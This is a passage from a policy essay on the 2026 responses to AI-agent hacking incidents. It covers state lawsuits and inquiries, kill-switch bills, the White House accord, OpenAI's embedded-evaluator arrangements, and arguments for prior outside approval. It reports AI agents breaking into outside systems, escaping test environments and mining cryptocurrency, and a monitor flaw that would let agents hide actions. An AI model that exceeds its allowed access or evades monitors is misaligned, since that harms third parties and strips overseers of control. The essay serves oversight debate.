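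California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state says in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to the company's technical report and the independent investigation it had commissioned. Other laboratories' agents also broke into companies, which is a better argument for suing those laboratories than for dropping this case. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

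### Other suits, inquiries and shutdown bills

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). This would be close to requiring prior approval, and a judge who agreed would have to decide who the third party is and what it should check. The suit also includes complaints about advertising and children's data, which may distract from this demand. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued separately under California's computer-access law, and OpenAI can argue in that case that it never intended the access.

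According to the Iowa Attorney General, Iowa and 14 other states sent OpenAI a letter asking it to stop the tests that had led to the breach until it showed that it could run them in a controlled way. This would have put the burden of proof on OpenAI, but a letter can't compel anyone. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced that Alabama, one of the 15 states, had also issued a subpoena in August. A subpoena can compel OpenAI to answer questions, but it doesn't stop the tests.

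Inquiries by other governments have similar limits. They can bring out facts that neither the company nor the government had volunteered, but usually months later. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. In Australia, the Senate called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify, and in November the government tabled papers that corrected its early account of the Medicare breach.

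The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, Stan reported. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the switch to the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked that bill in September, and neither bill had become law by late that month. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works. Federal legislators are debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters.

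A shutdown order can limit the damage only if the government knows which company to send it to. Until OpenAI realised that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own, the secretary would not have known to send the order to OpenAI.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment and ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team is to check that these controls work, followed by an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee is to receive the reports and make sure the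 company fixes any problems.

The accord can't stop access, penalise anyone or make a company report an incident to the public. It doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who checks it and how. Following the accord might still have helped OpenAI in July, because a team assigned to check the monitoring should have noticed that the hacking tests weren't monitored. A company that signs the accord and then ignores it might also face a claim for misleading the public, like the one California has brought, but the promises may be too general to support such a claim.

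The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. So far the federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The scheme concerns releases, so it would not have covered the July tests. On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about February 1, 2027).

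### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same.

From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's AI monitoring system. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, and a possible way for Codex agents to escape their security limits and act with a user's full permissions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, though the evaluators have not verified this.

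Two outsiders found such holes in three weeks, which is a good argument for giving more outsiders access. But while OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got only a broad summary, published on October 22. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

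In September, OpenAI set out its own expectations, which include time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is normal practice for security flaws, because publishing too early helps attackers, but it is harder to justify for findings about how the company makes decisions.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the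 internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares this arrangement to contract work, which seems fair, although Goodfire will also publish some findings.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, and safety cases. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends. It provides the computing but doesn't pay for the work.

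Transluce controls its own report and will list the requests that OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may tell readers if this affected its conclusions. However, Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap, since an unreleased model did most of the attacking in July.

The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has said that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring. So an evaluator's finding could stop a release if the committee acted on it. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, but it cannot stop a run.

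Apollo has stricter rules about conversations with employees. It can publish what they tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would probably make employees hesitate to warn Apollo about a bad decision.

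All this is much less than Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had proposed in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of the terms largely matches what the assessors have published.

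Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired have also called the arrangement a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may make remaining staff more guarded with assessors.

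OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Companies also worry that an evaluator could take their secrets to a rival. These are reasonable grounds for starting carefully, but Anthropic faces the same risk and gave METR employee-level access in October. An assessor with Transluce's narrow access could tell whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, but probably not who knew about the message board before July 7.

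### Should an outside body have to approve access first?

A stronger proposal would require a laboratory to get approval from someone outside it before starting a risky test or training run. Supporters argue that the people at risk have no say in the decision. For example, the student who spotted the malware in AISI's exercise had never agreed to take part. A public body could refuse permission on behalf of people like him.

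But AISI, which opened the connection, is a public body. It was running the test and wanted the results, so we can't infer much from its mistake about how an approver with no stake in the outcome would have decided. The mistake does show that working for a government doesn't by itself make people cautious.

Supporters of prior approval also argue that companies find their own failures late, as Anthropic did with the Opus 4.6 incident and OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. The record clearly supports them, but it justifies prior approval only if the approver would have noticed what the company missed. Anthropic would have stated in good faith that its test machines were offline, and an official reading the application would have had no reason to doubt it. But an official who tried to load a web page from every test machine might have found the open connection in minutes.

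The July restart is the strongest argument for requiring outside approval, because OpenAI's staff had already seen the warning signs but its leaders did not know about all of them. If OpenAI had been required to tell an outsider about any recent escapes from that environment, someone would have had to ask the staff. The outsider would have been very unlikely to approve the restart after hearing the answer.

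Requiring approval would not have helped the Philadelphia police. No sensible rule would make a company apply before letting a small model invent example tasks for web pages, because it would also cover an enormous amount of harmless work.

Opponents of prior approval say it would be too slow, and they are right about individual jobs, because a researcher may start dozens in a week. An approver could instead rule on types of work and on restarts after an escape. Waiting a week before its riskiest tests would have delayed OpenAI less than its August pause did.

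The objection about expertise is partly right. Few people outside the laboratories can judge these systems, and an enforcement unit of 36 could not review many applications. METR and Redwood have shown that outsiders can find what a company missed, but only a small group of organisations does this work, and demand for them is now widespread. They also depend on the companies' goodwill, and the investigators of the Hugging Face breach admitted that this had influenced their report. An approver with a legal right of entry would not need that goodwill.

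A rule that bound every American laboratory would give each less reason to fear that a pause would help a rival. But it wouldn't bind laboratories abroad, such as the Alibaba-linked team whose agent mined cryptocurrency. A country that required approval for all training could fall behind one that didn't, while requiring a check on the network before a hacking test would set it back very little.

The hardest objection to letting an official refuse training runs is that the official could use that power to favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to a single cabinet secretary. Nobody can know from the record how often it would be abused, because no such approver has existed. OpenAI already complains that California has singled it out by suing it, though the state still has to prove its case before a judge. The company would have more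 reason to complain about an official who could refuse its runs without going to court. Deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce the danger, but the scope of the power matters more. An official who licensed every large training run could decide which companies stayed in business, while one who could only keep a hacking test offline until somebody had checked the network would have little opportunity for favouritism.
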